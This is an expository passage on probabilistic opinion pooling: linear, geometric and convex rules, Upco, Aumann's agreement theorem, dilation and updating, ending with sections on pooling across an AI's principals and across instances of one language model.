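The rules give similar numbers but preserve different agreements. Suppose Rodrigo and Stefan both give no rain a probability of 1/2, but Rodrigo gives heavy rain 1/6 and light rain 1/3, while Stefan gives them 1/3 and 1/6. The geometric rule raises the probability of no rain to about 0.51, because it multiplies their probabilities for each kind of rain and then rescales everything. It would have given exactly 0.5 if they had distinguished only rain from no rain.

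The geometric rule therefore violates *marginalization*, the requirement that a group get the same result whether it pools before or after dropping distinctions it doesn't need. Stewart and Ojea Quintana present this axiom alongside two other standard ones in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling with Imprecise Probabilities*. *Zero preservation* requires the group to give an event probability 0 if every member does. *Unanimity preservation* requires the group to adopt the members' probability function if they all share one. The geometric rule satisfies unanimity preservation but not the stronger version that Elkin and Pettigrew also consider, which requires the group to preserve agreement about a single event, such as Rodrigo and Stefan's.

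Linear pooling satisfies all of these axioms. When there are at least three mutually exclusive events, it is the only precise rule that satisfies both marginalization and zero preservation. Kevin McConway proved that marginalization holds exactly when the group's probability for an event is a function only of the members' probabilities for that event. Zero preservation then makes the function the same for every event. For two events that can't both happen, the group's probabilities must add up just as the members' do, so the function must be a weighted sum.

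### When everyone agrees that two events are independent

Two events A and B are independent under p if p(A and B) = p(A) × p(B), so that learning that one occurred doesn't change the probability of the other. Suppose two members both think A and B are independent. One gives each event a probability of 0.2, and the other gives each 0.8.

| | P(A) | P(B) | P(A and B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
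| Second member | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.34 |

Independence would require 0.25 in the last cell. Under the average, learning A raises the probability of B from 0.5 to 0.34/0.5 = 0.68, although both members think A is irrelevant to B. With weights w and 1 − w, the gap is

w × (1 − w) × [p_1(A) − p_2(A)] × [p_1(B) − p_2(B)],

which here is 0.25 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.09. It disappears only if one member gets all the weight or the two agree about at least one of the events. Elkin and Pettigrew attribute this result to Laddaga and to Lehrer and Wagner.

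A different precise rule can keep A and B independent only by giving up another of the members' agreements or by copying one member. Both members put the chance that A and B match, meaning that both happen or neither does, at 0.04 + 0.64 = 0.68. If the group treats A and B as independent with probabilities a and b, the chance of a match is 0.68 only if (2a − 1) × (2b − 1) = 0.36. Within the members' range of 0.2 to 0.8, neither factor can exceed 0.6 in absolute value, so a and b must both be 0.2 or both be 0.8, which are the two members' own probabilities. The equal-weight geometric rule keeps A and B independent, at 0.5 each, but lowers the chance of a match to 0.5.

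The geometric rule does not always preserve independence either. Suppose two members each give A and B probabilities of 0.5 and consider them independent, but distinguish two ways in which both could happen. One member assigns the first way a probability of 0.2 and the second 0.05, and the other member does the reverse. The equal-weight geometric rule then gives A and B probabilities of about 0.47 each and their conjunction about 0.21, but independence would require about 0.22.

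How much this matters depends on why the members disagree. If A and B are heads on the first and second tosses of one coin, the members may agree that the tosses don't influence each other and differ only about the coin's bias. Someone who doesn't know which member is right about the bias should treat A as evidence for B, so the average correctly makes them dependent. That dependence is harder to defend when A is rain in Paris and B is a fall in the price of copper.

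Elkin and Pettigrew report an argument by Henry Kyburg and Michael Pittarelli that a group which doesn't preserve its members' judgments of independence will accept bets that lose whatever happens. Averaging alone can't cause this, because prices that all come from one probability function can't produce a sure loss. But the group could lose if it also acted on its members' shared judgment that A and B are independent. It might buy a ticket on "A and B" for 0.34, the average of the members' probabilities for "A and B", and sell one for 0.25, the product of their average probabilities for A and for B, losing 0.09 for certain.

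### Keeping all the averages

Stewart and Ojea Quintana drop the assumption that a group of precise believers must end up with a precise belief. Under their *convex pooling*, the group's credal set is the convex hull of the members' probability functions. The unanimity rule with shared tastes gives the same set, but they argue for it from axioms about probability. Convex pooling satisfies marginalization, zero preservation and unanimity preservation when these axioms are applied to sets of probabilities. Unlike linear pooling, it is also compatible with updating on shared evidence. For any event, the group's range runs from the lowest of the members' probabilities to the highest.

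Stewart and Ojea Quintana defend the hull with Levi's account of consensus. When people who disagree begin a joint inquiry, they can keep the beliefs they share and suspend judgment about the rest, so that nobody has to concede the disputed point in advance. Because probabilities aren't true or false, Levi takes suspending judgment between two of them to mean ruling neither out for use in inference and decisions. Further evidence can then settle the matter. A group that adopts a single average instead resolves the conflict by bargaining before anyone has investigated.

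This supports keeping both members' functions more clearly than it supports adding the averages. If Ann gives heads a probability of 0.3 and Ben gives it 0.7, they agree that 0.5 is wrong, so one might expect a consensus that preserves agreement to exclude it. Stewart and Ojea Quintana raise this objection themselves and answer, with Levi, that averages are potential resolutions of the conflict and that people who suspend judgment should keep them open.

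The independence example counts against that answer. The hull contains the average, under which A and B are not independent, so the consensus loses a shared judgment it was meant to preserve. Stewart and Ojea Quintana point out that the hull preserves a weaker property, which they call *confirmational irrelevance*, meaning that learning A does not change the group's range for B. Before the group learns A, that range is 0.2 to 0.8. Afterwards, each function in the hull still gives B a weighted average of 0.2 and 0.8, though with different weights, so the range stays the same. Under the average, however, the probability of B rises from 0.5 to 0.68.

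A group can preserve independence by keeping only the probability functions its members hold. Elkin and Pettigrew find that, of the rules they discuss, only this non-convex union satisfies all their axioms.

| Does the rule preserve | Linear | Geometric | Convex hull | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginalization | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Events that all give probability 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
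| Agreement on every probability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agreement on one event's probability | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Unanimous independence | No | No | No | Yes |
| The irrelevance of one event to another's range | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The geometric rule satisfies zero preservation trivially, because its usual version requires members to give every state a positive probability.

The union works less well for members who are imprecise. If a member's credal set is convex and leaves the probabilities of both A and B open, some function in it makes the two events dependent, so the set contains no strict judgment of independence for the group to preserve. For such members, Stewart and Ojea Quintana suggest taking the hull of all their sets together, which gives the range of 10 to 60 percent for France and Britain in the earlier examples.

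Including the averages matters only if they affect what the group's choice rule allows, as they did when E-admissibility allowed Ann and Ben's sure 60.

Elkin and Pettigrew give another reason, based on accuracy, to take the averages seriously. Each member can calculate how accurate they expect any probability function to be, measured for example by its squared distance from the truth. Pettigrew proved that if a group adopts a single function outside the hull, there is another function that every member expects to be more accurate. If the group's function lies in the hull, there is no such alternative. Rodrigo and Stefan both expect their average to be slightly more accurate than the geometric result. Elkin and Pettigrew use this to argue for linear pooling when everyone in the group must be able to endorse its credences. The argument also singles out the hull without reference to acts or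 tastes, though it doesn't follow that a group should hold the whole hull at once.

### What happens as members join

Robert Nau objected that as a group grows, the union of its members' opinions comes to reflect the least informative ones and the intersection the most extreme ones, when one would hope for some convergence toward an average opinion. He also objected that neither method gives extra weight to members who know more.

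Stewart and Ojea Quintana reply that a wider range is appropriate if the aim is to find common ground, because larger groups usually have less in common. On their view, a group should reduce its uncertainty by gathering evidence, not by pooling. Someone outside the group who wants to learn from the members should treat their opinions as evidence and consider how reliable each one is. A member who knows little can widen their own range before joining.

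That reply is fair for a group about to start an inquiry, but it helps less if the group has to act now or if a member is far less modest than they should be. Elkin and Pettigrew consider an expert who knows that the group will use the hull or the union and reports a probability close to 0 or 1 that the evidence doesn't support. If the rest of the panel leans strongly the other way, the group may end up with a range of 0.01 to 0.99. Members gain influence under these rules by moving away from everyone else, whereas under the intersection they gain it by narrowing their ranges. Elkin and Pettigrew think that such an expert deserves little or no weight, but neither rule allows for weights, and they think it is unsettled how best to add them.

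A group could limit the influence of one extreme member by keeping only the probabilities that a majority of members find plausible. If France's range is 10 to 50 percent, Britain's is 40 to 60 and Spain's is 45 to 70, at least two of the three accept every probability from 40 to 60 percent. The hull would run from 10 to 70 percent and the intersection from 45 to 50. Adding a fourth member who insisted on 99 percent wouldn't extend the majority's range, but it would narrow the range to 45 to 50 percent, because a majority would then take three votes.

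But majority voting can fail to produce a usable belief. Suppose three detectives are each certain that a different one of three suspects is guilty. If they vote on each suspect separately, the majority gives every suspect a probability of 0, although one of them must be guilty. If they vote on whole probability functions, no function gets more than one vote.

All these rules also assume that the members have opinions about the same events. If Ben has never considered an event that Ann has studied, one could assign him the full range from 0 to 1, but the hull would then also run from 0 to 1, and what Ann knows about the event would be lost. Leaving Ben out for that event would keep Ann's opinion, but the group would then need a way to combine it with the opinions they both hold about other events.

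### Prices that no member regrets

In *Regret Averse Opinion Aggregation*, Elkin (2021) argues for sets of probabilities by asking what bets a group would make. Suppose a ticket pays 1 if A happens. An agent with a precise probability for A will buy or sell the ticket at a price equal to that probability. An agent with a credal set will pay at most the set's lowest probability for A and sell for no less than the highest.

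Elkin's criterion, *No Regrets*, requires that no member think the group has paid too much or sold too cheaply. A member whose probability for A is p has a regret of max(u − p, 0) if the group buys a bet on A at price u, and max(p − u, 0) if it sells at that price. Elkin means regret at the time of the bet, before anyone knows the outcome.

Linear pooling fails whenever members disagree and more than one has positive weight. If Ann puts A at 0.3 and Ben puts it at 0.7, and the group trades at their average of 0.5, Ann regrets buying and Ben regrets selling, by 0.2 each. Ann would have no regret if the group bought at 0.3, but a weighted average equals 0.3 only if she has all the weight. Elkin compares this with *opinion agglomeration*, which takes the convex hull of all the members' credal sets. The group then buys for at most 0.3 and sells for at least 0.7, so neither member regrets a trade.

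In Elkin's illustration, a couple look at a used car priced at $10,000. One thinks it is worth that much and the other thinks at most $6,000. They compromise on $8,000, which the second person regrets immediately, and a professional appraiser later confirms the lower figure. But the appraiser could just as well have confirmed the higher one, and then the cautious rule would have made them miss a bargain.

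Elkin replies that people regret a bet they didn't make only after they learn the outcome. This is hard to accept, because if someone offers the ticket on A for 0.5 and the group refuses, Ben already expects to have lost 0.2. No Regrets counts the bad deals a group makes but not the good ones it turns down, so a group that found every probability plausible and hardly ever traded would satisfy it.

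The experimental evidence shows that people behave cautiously. Elkin cites a study by Keller, Sarin and Sounderpandian in which pairs of people offered less than individuals did for a bet on an urn with an unknown mixture of balls. In another, by Weaver and Frederick, people who had heard that a box of candy sold for $4.00 at a movie theater wanted an average of $2.88 to sell it but would pay only $1.54 for it. Weaver and Frederick attribute the gap to a dislike of bad deals. Elkin acknowledges that whether groups behave the same way is an open question, and even if they do, it wouldn't follow that they should.

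### Desirable gambles and Arrow's theorem

Casanova, Miranda and Zaffalon, in *Joint desirability foundations of social choice and opinion pooling*, treat voting and pooling as one problem. They describe each member by the *gambles* that member would accept, where a gamble is a gain or loss of utility that depends on the state. A set of desirable gambles is *coherent* if it

- contains every gamble that might gain and can't lose,
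- excludes the gamble that pays 0 in every state,
- contains the sum of any two gambles in it, and
- contains every positive multiple of any gamble in it.

Such a set records both preferences and probabilities. An agent prefers f to g if the difference f − g is desirable. The agent's lower expectation for f is the highest price at which buying f is desirable, or the limit of such prices. Casanova and colleagues can also represent tastes by including prizes in the description of a state.

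In this framework, the *weak Pareto* condition requires the group to accept every gamble that all its members accept. *Independence of irrelevant alternatives* means that whether the group accepts a gamble may depend only on which members accept it. *Completeness* requires the group to accept either a gamble or its opposite, for every gamble other than 0. Casanova and colleagues prove a version of Arrow's theorem. If there are at least three states and the rule has to work for whatever complete preferences the members have, these conditions make one member a dictator.

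Without completeness, the group may be undecided, and Arrow's conditions produce an *oligarchy* instead of a dictator. An oligarchy is a fixed subgroup such that the group accepts exactly the gambles that everyone in the subgroup accepts. If the rule must also treat all members alike, the oligarchy includes everyone, which gives the unanimity rule again. When tastes agree, this rule amounts to convex pooling, since the matching credal set is the convex hull, apart from details about gambles with a lower expectation of exactly 0.

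Casanova and colleagues show how one member can limit what a group accepts, using the example of four friends planning a weekend. Alice is certain that it will be sunny, and Bob is certain only that it won't rain. Carol thinks sun is more likely than cloud, and David has no opinion. If all four count, the group accepts only gambles that can't lose, because David has no opinion. If only Alice and Bob count, the group can choose a long walk and a night in a cabin over an indoor party. The walk is worth 2 more than the party if it is sunny, the same if it is cloudy and 2 less if it rains, and both of them rule out rain.

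The most questionable condition in this argument is the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Casanova and colleagues doubt that it suits the pooling of beliefs, because it prevents the group from considering how strongly members favor or oppose a gamble. Suppose one member narrowly rejects a gamble that another values at 100. The group must give it the same verdict as a gamble that the first member values at −100 and the second narrowly accepts.

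Casanova and colleagues think that rationality requires weak Pareto. They include whose opinion applies in the description of the state, so the gambles each member finds desirable become gambles one would accept if that member's opinion applied. They prove that a coherent set of gambles can include all of these and the group's own choices if and only if the group satisfies weak Pareto. A group that refuses a gamble every member finds desirable is like someone who would accept a bet if they knew it would rain, and also if they knew it wouldn't, but refuses it before knowing the weather.

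If a group has precise beliefs, weak Pareto allows only weighted averages of the members' opinions, though the weights may change when the opinions do. This rules out geometric pooling. In the earlier three-state example, both members gave the third state a probability of 0.1, but the geometric rule gave it about 0.15. A gamble that gains 1 in either of the first two states and loses 7 in the third is then worth 0.2 to each member but about −0.2 to the group, so the group refuses it.

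The argument is persuasive if one of the members' opinions must be right, but someone who suspects that all of them are wrong has no reason to accept it. It also works better for beliefs than for tastes. In the duel, it makes sense to ask which man's forecast is correct, but neither man's wish to survive at the other's expense is a hypothesis about what society should want. Casanova and colleagues themselves derive the familiar dictatorship result for a precise group that uses fixed weights and keeps its probabilities separate from its utilities. They suggest giving up either precision or that separation, but the duel is a reason to doubt weak Pareto instead.

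## Agreement that rests on different evidence

Two engineers have the same goal of shutting down a pump if it is likely enough to be cracked. At first, both think a crack is as likely as not. Each then runs a separate test and gets a result that is four times as likely if the pump is cracked as if it is sound. Odds of 1 to 1 become 4 to 1, so each engineer reports a probability of 0.8. If the tests are independent, someone who had both results would multiply the odds by four twice and get 16 to 1, a probability of about 0.94.

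No method that keeps the group's credence within its members' range can give the engineers 0.94. Every weighted average of 0.8 and 0.8 is 0.8, and the convex hull and the intersection contain only that value. Suppose that, compared with leaving the pump running, shutting it down is worth 1 if it is cracked and −9 if it is sound. Each engineer then values the shutdown at 0.8 − 1.8 = −1 and votes against it. At the combined odds of 16 to 1, the shutdown is worth about +0.41. The engineers have the same tastes and neither has reasoned badly, but a group that respects their unanimous preference leaves the pump running even though their combined evidence favors shutting it down.

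Imprecise credences don't solve the problem. If both engineers had started with a range of 40 to 60 percent, each would now have a range of about 73 to 86 percent. Updating on both results would give a range of 91 to 96 percent, which doesn't overlap with theirs.

### Multiplying the odds

Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, propose a rule that does reach 0.94. They call it *Upco*, after the title. If one person gives an event a probability of p and another gives it q, both should move to

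pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)),

which amounts to multiplying their odds. With more than two possibilities, they multiply their probabilities for each one and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. Unlike the geometric rule, Upco doesn't take a root of the product, so agreement can push the result beyond anyone's initial opinion. Easwaran and colleagues call this *synergy*.

In an example from the philosopher David Christensen, a doctor is 97 percent sure of a dosage and asks an equally qualified colleague, who works it out independently and is 96 percent sure of the same dosage. Averaging would lower the first doctor's confidence to 96.5 percent, even though the colleague has confirmed the answer. The Upco rule would raise it to about 99.9 percent.

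Upco agrees with Bayesian updating under certain assumptions about how people form their opinions. Suppose the first engineer thinks her colleague's chance of reporting q is proportional to q if the pump is cracked and to 1 − q if it is sound. By Bayes' theorem, his report multiplies her odds by q/(1 − q), as Upco does. Many other assumptions give the same ratio, including some on which he is so cautious that he nearly always reports something close to 0.5. If she has several colleagues, their reports must also be independent given the true state of the pump.

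Easwaran and colleagues offer Upco as a shortcut for individuals, since few people have a prior opinion about what every stranger might report. Upco can go badly wrong when the reports aren't independent. If two people with credence 0.6 first update on each other's credences, both move to 0.69. A third person, who starts at 0.8 and then hears from both, ends up at 0.95 instead of 0.9, because the first two people's original opinions are each counted twice.

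Shared background information causes a similar error. Easwaran and colleagues imagine friends in Southern California who know that 80 percent of days there are sunny. If they have no other information about Saturday, they will all report 0.8, and multiplying their odds would treat the same fact as fresh evidence from each of them. The correction is to divide by the odds of the shared starting probability once for every person after the first. Two reports of 0.8 can then mean quite different things:

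| Shared starting probability | Effect of each person's own evidence | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | raised it to 0.8 | 0.94 |
| 0.8 | none | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | lowered it to 0.8 | 0.64 |

Richard Pettigrew and Jonathan Weisberg defend Upco as a way of adding another person's evidence to one's own. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) credits Franz Dietrich with showing that it does this for opinions about objective chances. For example, two people start out treating all values of a coin's chance x of landing heads as equally likely. One sees three heads and a tail, so her probability density for x is proportional to x³(1 − x). The other sees two of each, so his is proportional to x²(1 − x)². Upco multiplies these densities, and the result is proportional to x⁵(1 − x)³, which is what someone who had started the same way and seen all eight tosses would believe.

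That person would assign probability 0.6 to heads on the next toss. But if the two had applied Upco directly to their probabilities for heads on that toss, 2/3 and 1/2, they would have got 2/3. Their observations are independent given the coin's chance of heads but not given the result of the next toss, so they have to combine their opinions about the chance.

Pettigrew and Weisberg also prove that the order in which someone consults other people makes no difference under Upco, but can under every other standard rule. It can also make a difference under any alternative that has four minimal properties shared by linear and geometric pooling. They assume that a change in one opinion affects the rest by *Jeffrey conditionalization*, which leaves probabilities conditional on the event and on its negation unchanged.

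### Which rule fits which situation

Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, start from how a pair of reports came about and work out which rule combines them correctly. Their example uses reports of 0.3 and 0.8.

| What the two numbers represent | Correct rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities in two equally likely cases, only one of which applies | Average | 0.55 |
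| Opinions based on independent evidence, each with its log-odds exaggerated twofold | Geometric | 0.57 |
| Accurate opinions based on independent evidence and a prior of 0.5 | Upco | 0.63 |
| Chances of two independent events, either of which is sufficient | Probabilistic sum, p + q − pq | 0.86 |

In the first row, one report might be based on the assumption that the pump is an old model, and the other on the assumption that it is a new one. Learning both probabilities then gives no further evidence about the pump, and averaging is right.

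Tammet and colleagues check their derivations with simulations in which they know exactly how the reports arose, and then measure how much worse the wrong rule performs. They point out that different rules often lead to the same yes-or-no answer. All four results in the table are above one half, so a test that counts only correct answers at that threshold can't distinguish them. The choice of rule would matter to someone who needed a probability of at least 0.6 before acting.

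Real groups seldom know how their members' evidence overlaps, so forecasters sometimes compromise by averaging the log-odds and multiplying the result by a factor greater than 1. With two reports of 0.8, a factor of 1 gives 0.8, 1.5 gives 0.89 and 2 gives Upco's 0.94. Tammet and colleagues cite studies in which such factors improved scores in forecasting tournaments. The improvement fits the idea that forecasters have partly separate evidence, but it could also mean that they are individually too cautious.

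### When everyone would change their mind

With the engineers, pooling the evidence strengthened an opinion they already held. It can also reverse one. As Pivato and Tchouante report, Mongin and Pivato call this *complementary ignorance*. In their example, Alice and Bob will share the winnings from a bet on a card drawn from a deck with one joker. Bet f pays 1 if the card belongs to a suit, and bet g pays 1 if it is the joker. Alice privately learns that the card isn't black, and Bob learns that it isn't red. With slightly simplified probabilities, their beliefs are:

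| | Both at the start | Alice | Bob | Someone who knows what both know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a red card | 0.49 | 0.96 | 0 | 0 |
| Chance of the joker | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1 |
| Chance of a black card | 0.49 | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Value of f | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Value of g | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1 |

Alice and Bob both prefer f, but f is certain to lose. Either would switch to g if they learned what the other knows.

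The weaker Pareto principles meant to exclude spurious unanimity don't exclude this case. Common-belief Pareto applies because both members give the joker the same probability. Common-taste Pareto applies because they have the same utilities, and unanimity Pareto and no-betting Pareto therefore apply too. Dichotomous Pareto, which Pivato and Tchouante use for their theorem about beliefs, also applies because both bets have the same two outcomes. Every weighted average of Alice's and Bob's beliefs gives the joker a probability of 0.04, so the group prefers f under any belief in the hull.

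Pivato and Tchouante observe that a planner who knows the members' full beliefs could easily do better. Alice gives black a probability of zero and Bob gives red a probability of zero, so only the joker is left. Upco and the geometric rule both give the right answer, because a zero from either member makes the product zero. The engineers' case is harder, since their reports of 0.8 contain no zeros and don't show whether they ran two tests or read the results of one.

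These Pareto principles could be restricted to opinions people hold before they receive private information. Averaging Alice's and Bob's initial beliefs and then updating on everything they learned does give the joker a probability of 1. But as Mongin and Pivato point out, the planner has to use their updated beliefs to infer what they learned, and that information is enough to give the joker a probability of 1 without any averaging. They add that the line between a prior and an updated belief is partly conventional, because a prior reflects earlier evidence. The restriction therefore limits the principles to groups that have already shared their evidence, which excludes many groups that would want to use them.

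### What Aumann's theorem covers

An apparent remedy is for people to tell each other their opinions. In 1976, the economist Robert Aumann proved that two people who start with the same prior and update by conditionalization cannot "agree to disagree": if their probabilities for an event are *common knowledge*, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that both know the two probabilities, both know that both know them, and so on without end.

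To prove this, let M be everything that is common knowledge between Ann and Ben, and suppose Ann's probability for the event is a. Ann could have learned various things compatible with M, and her probability would be a after learning any of them. Her prior probability for the event given M is a weighted average of these values, so it is also a. By the same argument, Ben's prior probability given M equals his current probability, b. They have the same prior, so a = b.

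In the card example, Bob can identify the card by talking to Alice. If he knows that someone told her whether the card was black, he can infer from her report of 0.04 for the joker that the answer was no. He has already ruled out red, so he knows the card is the joker.

But the theorem guarantees only that the two probabilities are equal, not that they reflect all the evidence. Suppose two fair coins are tossed, and Ann sees only the first and Ben only the second. A ticket pays 1 if the coins match. Whatever they see, both put the chance of a match at 0.5, and this is common knowledge. Both prefer the ticket to a sure 0.4, although their combined evidence shows whether it will pay. They learn nothing by exchanging probabilities, and Upco leaves them at 0.5, so to find out whether the ticket pays they have to share what they saw.

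The common prior is also a strong assumption. If Ann and Ben start with different credences about a coin, 0.3 and 0.7, they can know everything about each other's beliefs and still disagree. Klaus Nehring, and later Christopher Chambers and Takashi Hayashi, restricted the Pareto principle to cases where it is common knowledge that everyone prefers the same option. If the group also prefers any act that is better in every state, even this restricted principle requires the members to have the same prior for events that are common knowledge.

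### Learning that widens a credal set

Aumann's theorem can fail for imprecise members even if they start with the same credal set, because learning something can widen a range of probabilities, an effect called *dilation*.

Ann and Ben both know that one coin is fair. They put the chance that a second coin lands heads anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, and they think the tosses are independent. After both tosses, someone tells Ann whether the two coins landed the same way. If they did, the probability that the fair coin landed heads equals the second coin's chance of heads, so Ann's range for it widens from exactly 0.5 to 0.2–0.8. If they didn't, it equals the second coin's chance of tails, which has the same range. Ann knows in advance that either answer will make her less certain about the fair coin.

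Ben hears nothing and stays at 0.5. He knows that Ann's range is now 0.2 to 0.8, whichever answer she got, and she knows that he is still at 0.5. Their beliefs are therefore common knowledge but still differ. Aumann's argument fails because Ann's range is the same after either answer, while a single probability function in her set can give heads 0.3 after one answer and 0.7 after the other. These two values average to 0.5, as the proof requires.

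Critics see dilation as a serious defect of credal sets because a cautious agent might pay to avoid free information. Defenders reply that Ann's belief should widen, because the answer links the fair coin to one she knows little about. That seems right for Ann, but it has an awkward effect on the group. Before she heard the answer, she and Ben both preferred a ticket worth 1 if the fair coin landed heads to a sure 0.4. After she hears it, the group can no longer rank the two options under the unanimity rule.

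### Pooling before or after learning

When everyone receives the same evidence, the group must decide whether to pool before or after its members update, as in Yang's outbreak example. A pooling rule *commutes with conditionalization* if both orders give the same result.

With linear pooling, the result can depend on whether people average their probabilities before or after learning new evidence. In an example from Easwaran and colleagues, two people treat two coin tosses as independent. The first gives heads a probability of 1/3 on each toss, and the second gives it 2/3. If they learn that the first toss landed heads, neither changes their opinion about the second toss, so averaging afterward gives heads a probability of 1/2. If they average first, two heads get a probability of (1/9 + 4/9)/2 = 5/18, and heads followed by tails gets 4/18. Learning that the first toss landed heads then raises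 the probability of heads on the second to 5/9.

The extra weight on heads comes from the second person's better prediction. When a group updates an average on evidence E, each member's new weight is proportional to

w_i × p_i(E),

the old weight times the probability that member gave to E. Here, equal weights become 1/3 and 2/3, and 1/3 × 1/3 + 2/3 × 2/3 = 5/9. Averaging after the members update resets the weights and discards this information.

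Stewart and Ojea Quintana's *Learning and Pooling, Pooling and Learning* reviews several reasons for wanting a rule to commute with updating. If it doesn't, someone could manipulate the group by choosing when to disclose evidence, and a bettor could exploit the group's changing probabilities. The geometric rule commutes, which is why Dietrich's requirement that a group update correctly leads to geometric group beliefs. If both engineers had read the same test result, geometric pooling would give 0.8 in either order. Upco would give 0.8 if they pooled first but 0.94 if they updated first, because it would count the test twice. The engineers would report the same numbers whether they had read one shared result or two separate ones, so no rule that uses only their reports and their prior can be right in both cases.

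Convex pooling commutes as well, a result Stewart and Ojea Quintana credit to Levi and to Girón and Ríos. Updating an average changes its weights, but the group keeps the averages for all possible weights, so it ends up with the same set whether it pools or updates first. Stewart and Ojea Quintana prove that this also holds for evidence that makes some states more likely than others without ruling any out. With suitable definitions, the result extends to Jeffrey conditionalization and to *imaging*, which moves the probability of each excluded state to the most similar state that remains. No precise rule commutes with as many kinds of learning. Linear pooling commutes with imaging but not with conditionalization, and geometric pooling commutes with conditionalization but not with imaging.

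However, a convex group never gives more weight to members who have predicted better. If the two people in the coin example considered a long series of tosses, the group's range for the next toss would still be 1/3 to 2/3 after twenty heads in a row, even though the second person had given that run about a million times the probability that the first had.

This is why Yang rejects full commutativity. An impossibility theorem in the same paper shows that if a precise group respects every unanimous preference and never values an act less when all its members value it more, it can satisfy full commutativity only by copying one member.

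### Shifting weight toward better predictions

Andrew Critch found in 2017 that if people with different priors plan ahead together, they may want their influence over decisions to depend on their predictions. He considered an AI system that makes a series of choices for several people, whom he calls principals. Each principal has their own utilities and judges the whole plan by their own prior. A plan is Pareto optimal if no other plan is better for one principal and at least as good for the rest, each by their own estimate.

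If the system can choose between plans at random, every Pareto-optimal plan maximizes some weighted sum of the principals' initial expected utilities. After a series of observations h, the system must then choose whatever maximizes the sum of

w_i × p_i(h) × (principal i's expected utility given h).

The factor p_i(h) is the probability that principal i's prior assigned to the observations, so principals gain weight as their predictions come true. Nishant Desai, Critch and Stuart Russell developed this result in 2018 under the name *negotiable reinforcement learning*, and they built a simple agent to study its behavior. If the principals share a prior, the factor is the same for all of them and cancels, leaving Harsanyi's fixed weights.

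For example, Ann values only wine and gives heads a probability of 0.3, while Ben values only cheese and gives heads 0.7. The system hands out one prize, wine or cheese, after observing a coin toss. If Ann and Ben start with equal weights, Ben's weight is higher after heads and Ann's is higher after tails. The system therefore plans to give cheese after heads and wine after tails, which both prefer to the reverse.

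A group with a fixed belief and fixed tastes can't strictly prefer a plan that gives cheese on heads and wine on tails to giving the same prize either way. Once the coin has landed, the group's probability for heads no longer matters. After heads, it gives cheese only if it values cheese at least as much as wine, and after tails, it gives wine only if it values wine at least as much as cheese. So it can follow the plan only if it values the two equally, and then it would be just as willing to give wine on heads and cheese on tails.

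The shift in weight can become extreme. Suppose Ann and Ben treat three tosses as independent, and Ann gives heads a probability of 0.3 on each toss while Ben gives it 0.7. Three heads then have a probability of 0.027 for Ann and 0.343 for Ben. After three heads, the system would give up a gain of 10 for Ann to secure a gain of 1 for Ben. Ann agreed to this in advance because she thought three heads very unlikely, but now that everyone knows the outcome, her wishes count for less only because she predicted badly. The plan is in effect a bet between them, so anyone who objects to the duel has reason to object to the plan too. If their priors differ because each has private evidence, they should share that evidence before agreeing to a plan.

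Critch's result assumes precise priors. If Ann's probability of heads on each toss ranges from 0.2 to 0.5 and Ben's from 0.4 to 0.8, three heads could make Ben's weight 64 times Ann's or about half of hers, depending on which probabilities the system uses.

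## Whether the theorems apply to instances of one AI model

A developer can run many instances of one AI model at once and give each a different part of a task. The instances may form different credences and still have to act together. No published work appears to apply the Pareto theorems to such a group, so the argument here is an inference from the theorems' premises.

It isn't obvious what should count as a member. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) discusses several candidates from the philosopher David Chalmers, including the model itself, the hardware that runs it, and the model as it runs in a single conversation. The last fits best here, because instances differ in their evidence through their *context*, the text each can currently read. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) mentions the further question of whether separate memories and isolation from one another make simultaneous runs different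 agents. The theorems don't depend on the answer, since they need only a credal set and a utility function for each member.

### Does an instance have a credal set?

The range of answers an instance gives to a repeated question can misrepresent its credal set. Suppose someone asks an instance twenty times how likely a drug is to work and gets answers from 0.6 to 0.8. A language model generates text by drawing each piece at random from a probability distribution, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. At a temperature of zero, all twenty answers would be practically the same, although the instance would have the same evidence. The range can also be too narrow, since an instance with no evidence about a coin's bias might answer 0.5 every time, just as it would if it had conclusive evidence that the coin was fair.

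Noise also leads to different choices than imprecision does. If offered either a sure 0.7 or a ticket worth 1 if the drug works, a noisy instance will pick the ticket in some runs and the sure amount in others. An agent with a credal set of 0.6 to 0.8 leaves the two unranked every time. Consistent answers also need not be well calibrated. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) studied how language models interpret verbal expressions of probability and found that consistency and calibration were only loosely related.

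In *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) instead build a credal set from several versions of one model. They fine-tune the model several times on the same data, with different settings and resampled training examples, and take the convex hull of the resulting probability functions. They object to averaging the versions because an average hides whether the versions agree. Suppose a question has five possible answers, and each of five versions gives a different answer a probability of 0.8 and the other four 0.05 each. The average is 0.2 for every answer, the same as if all five versions had given every answer 0.2. The credal set gives each answer a range of 0.05 to 0.8 in the first case and exactly 0.2 in the second.

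Their system returns a single answer only if that answer's lowest probability exceeds the highest probability of every other answer. This rule, called *interval dominance*, is even more cautious than maximality. For example, one version might give answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.45 and 0.05, while another gives them 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Both versions give A the highest probability. But A's lowest probability is 0.4 and B's highest is 0.45, so the system returns both A and B.

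In multiple-choice tests with three open models, the system committed to one answer on 73 to 91 percent of questions and got 89 to 98 percent of those right. When the experimenters corrupted the text that came with the questions, the share on which it committed fell from 87–92 percent to 65–71 percent. A credal set should respond to worse evidence in roughly this way. However, the set depends on which versions the developer trains, and an ordinary instance has no such set because it runs only one version.

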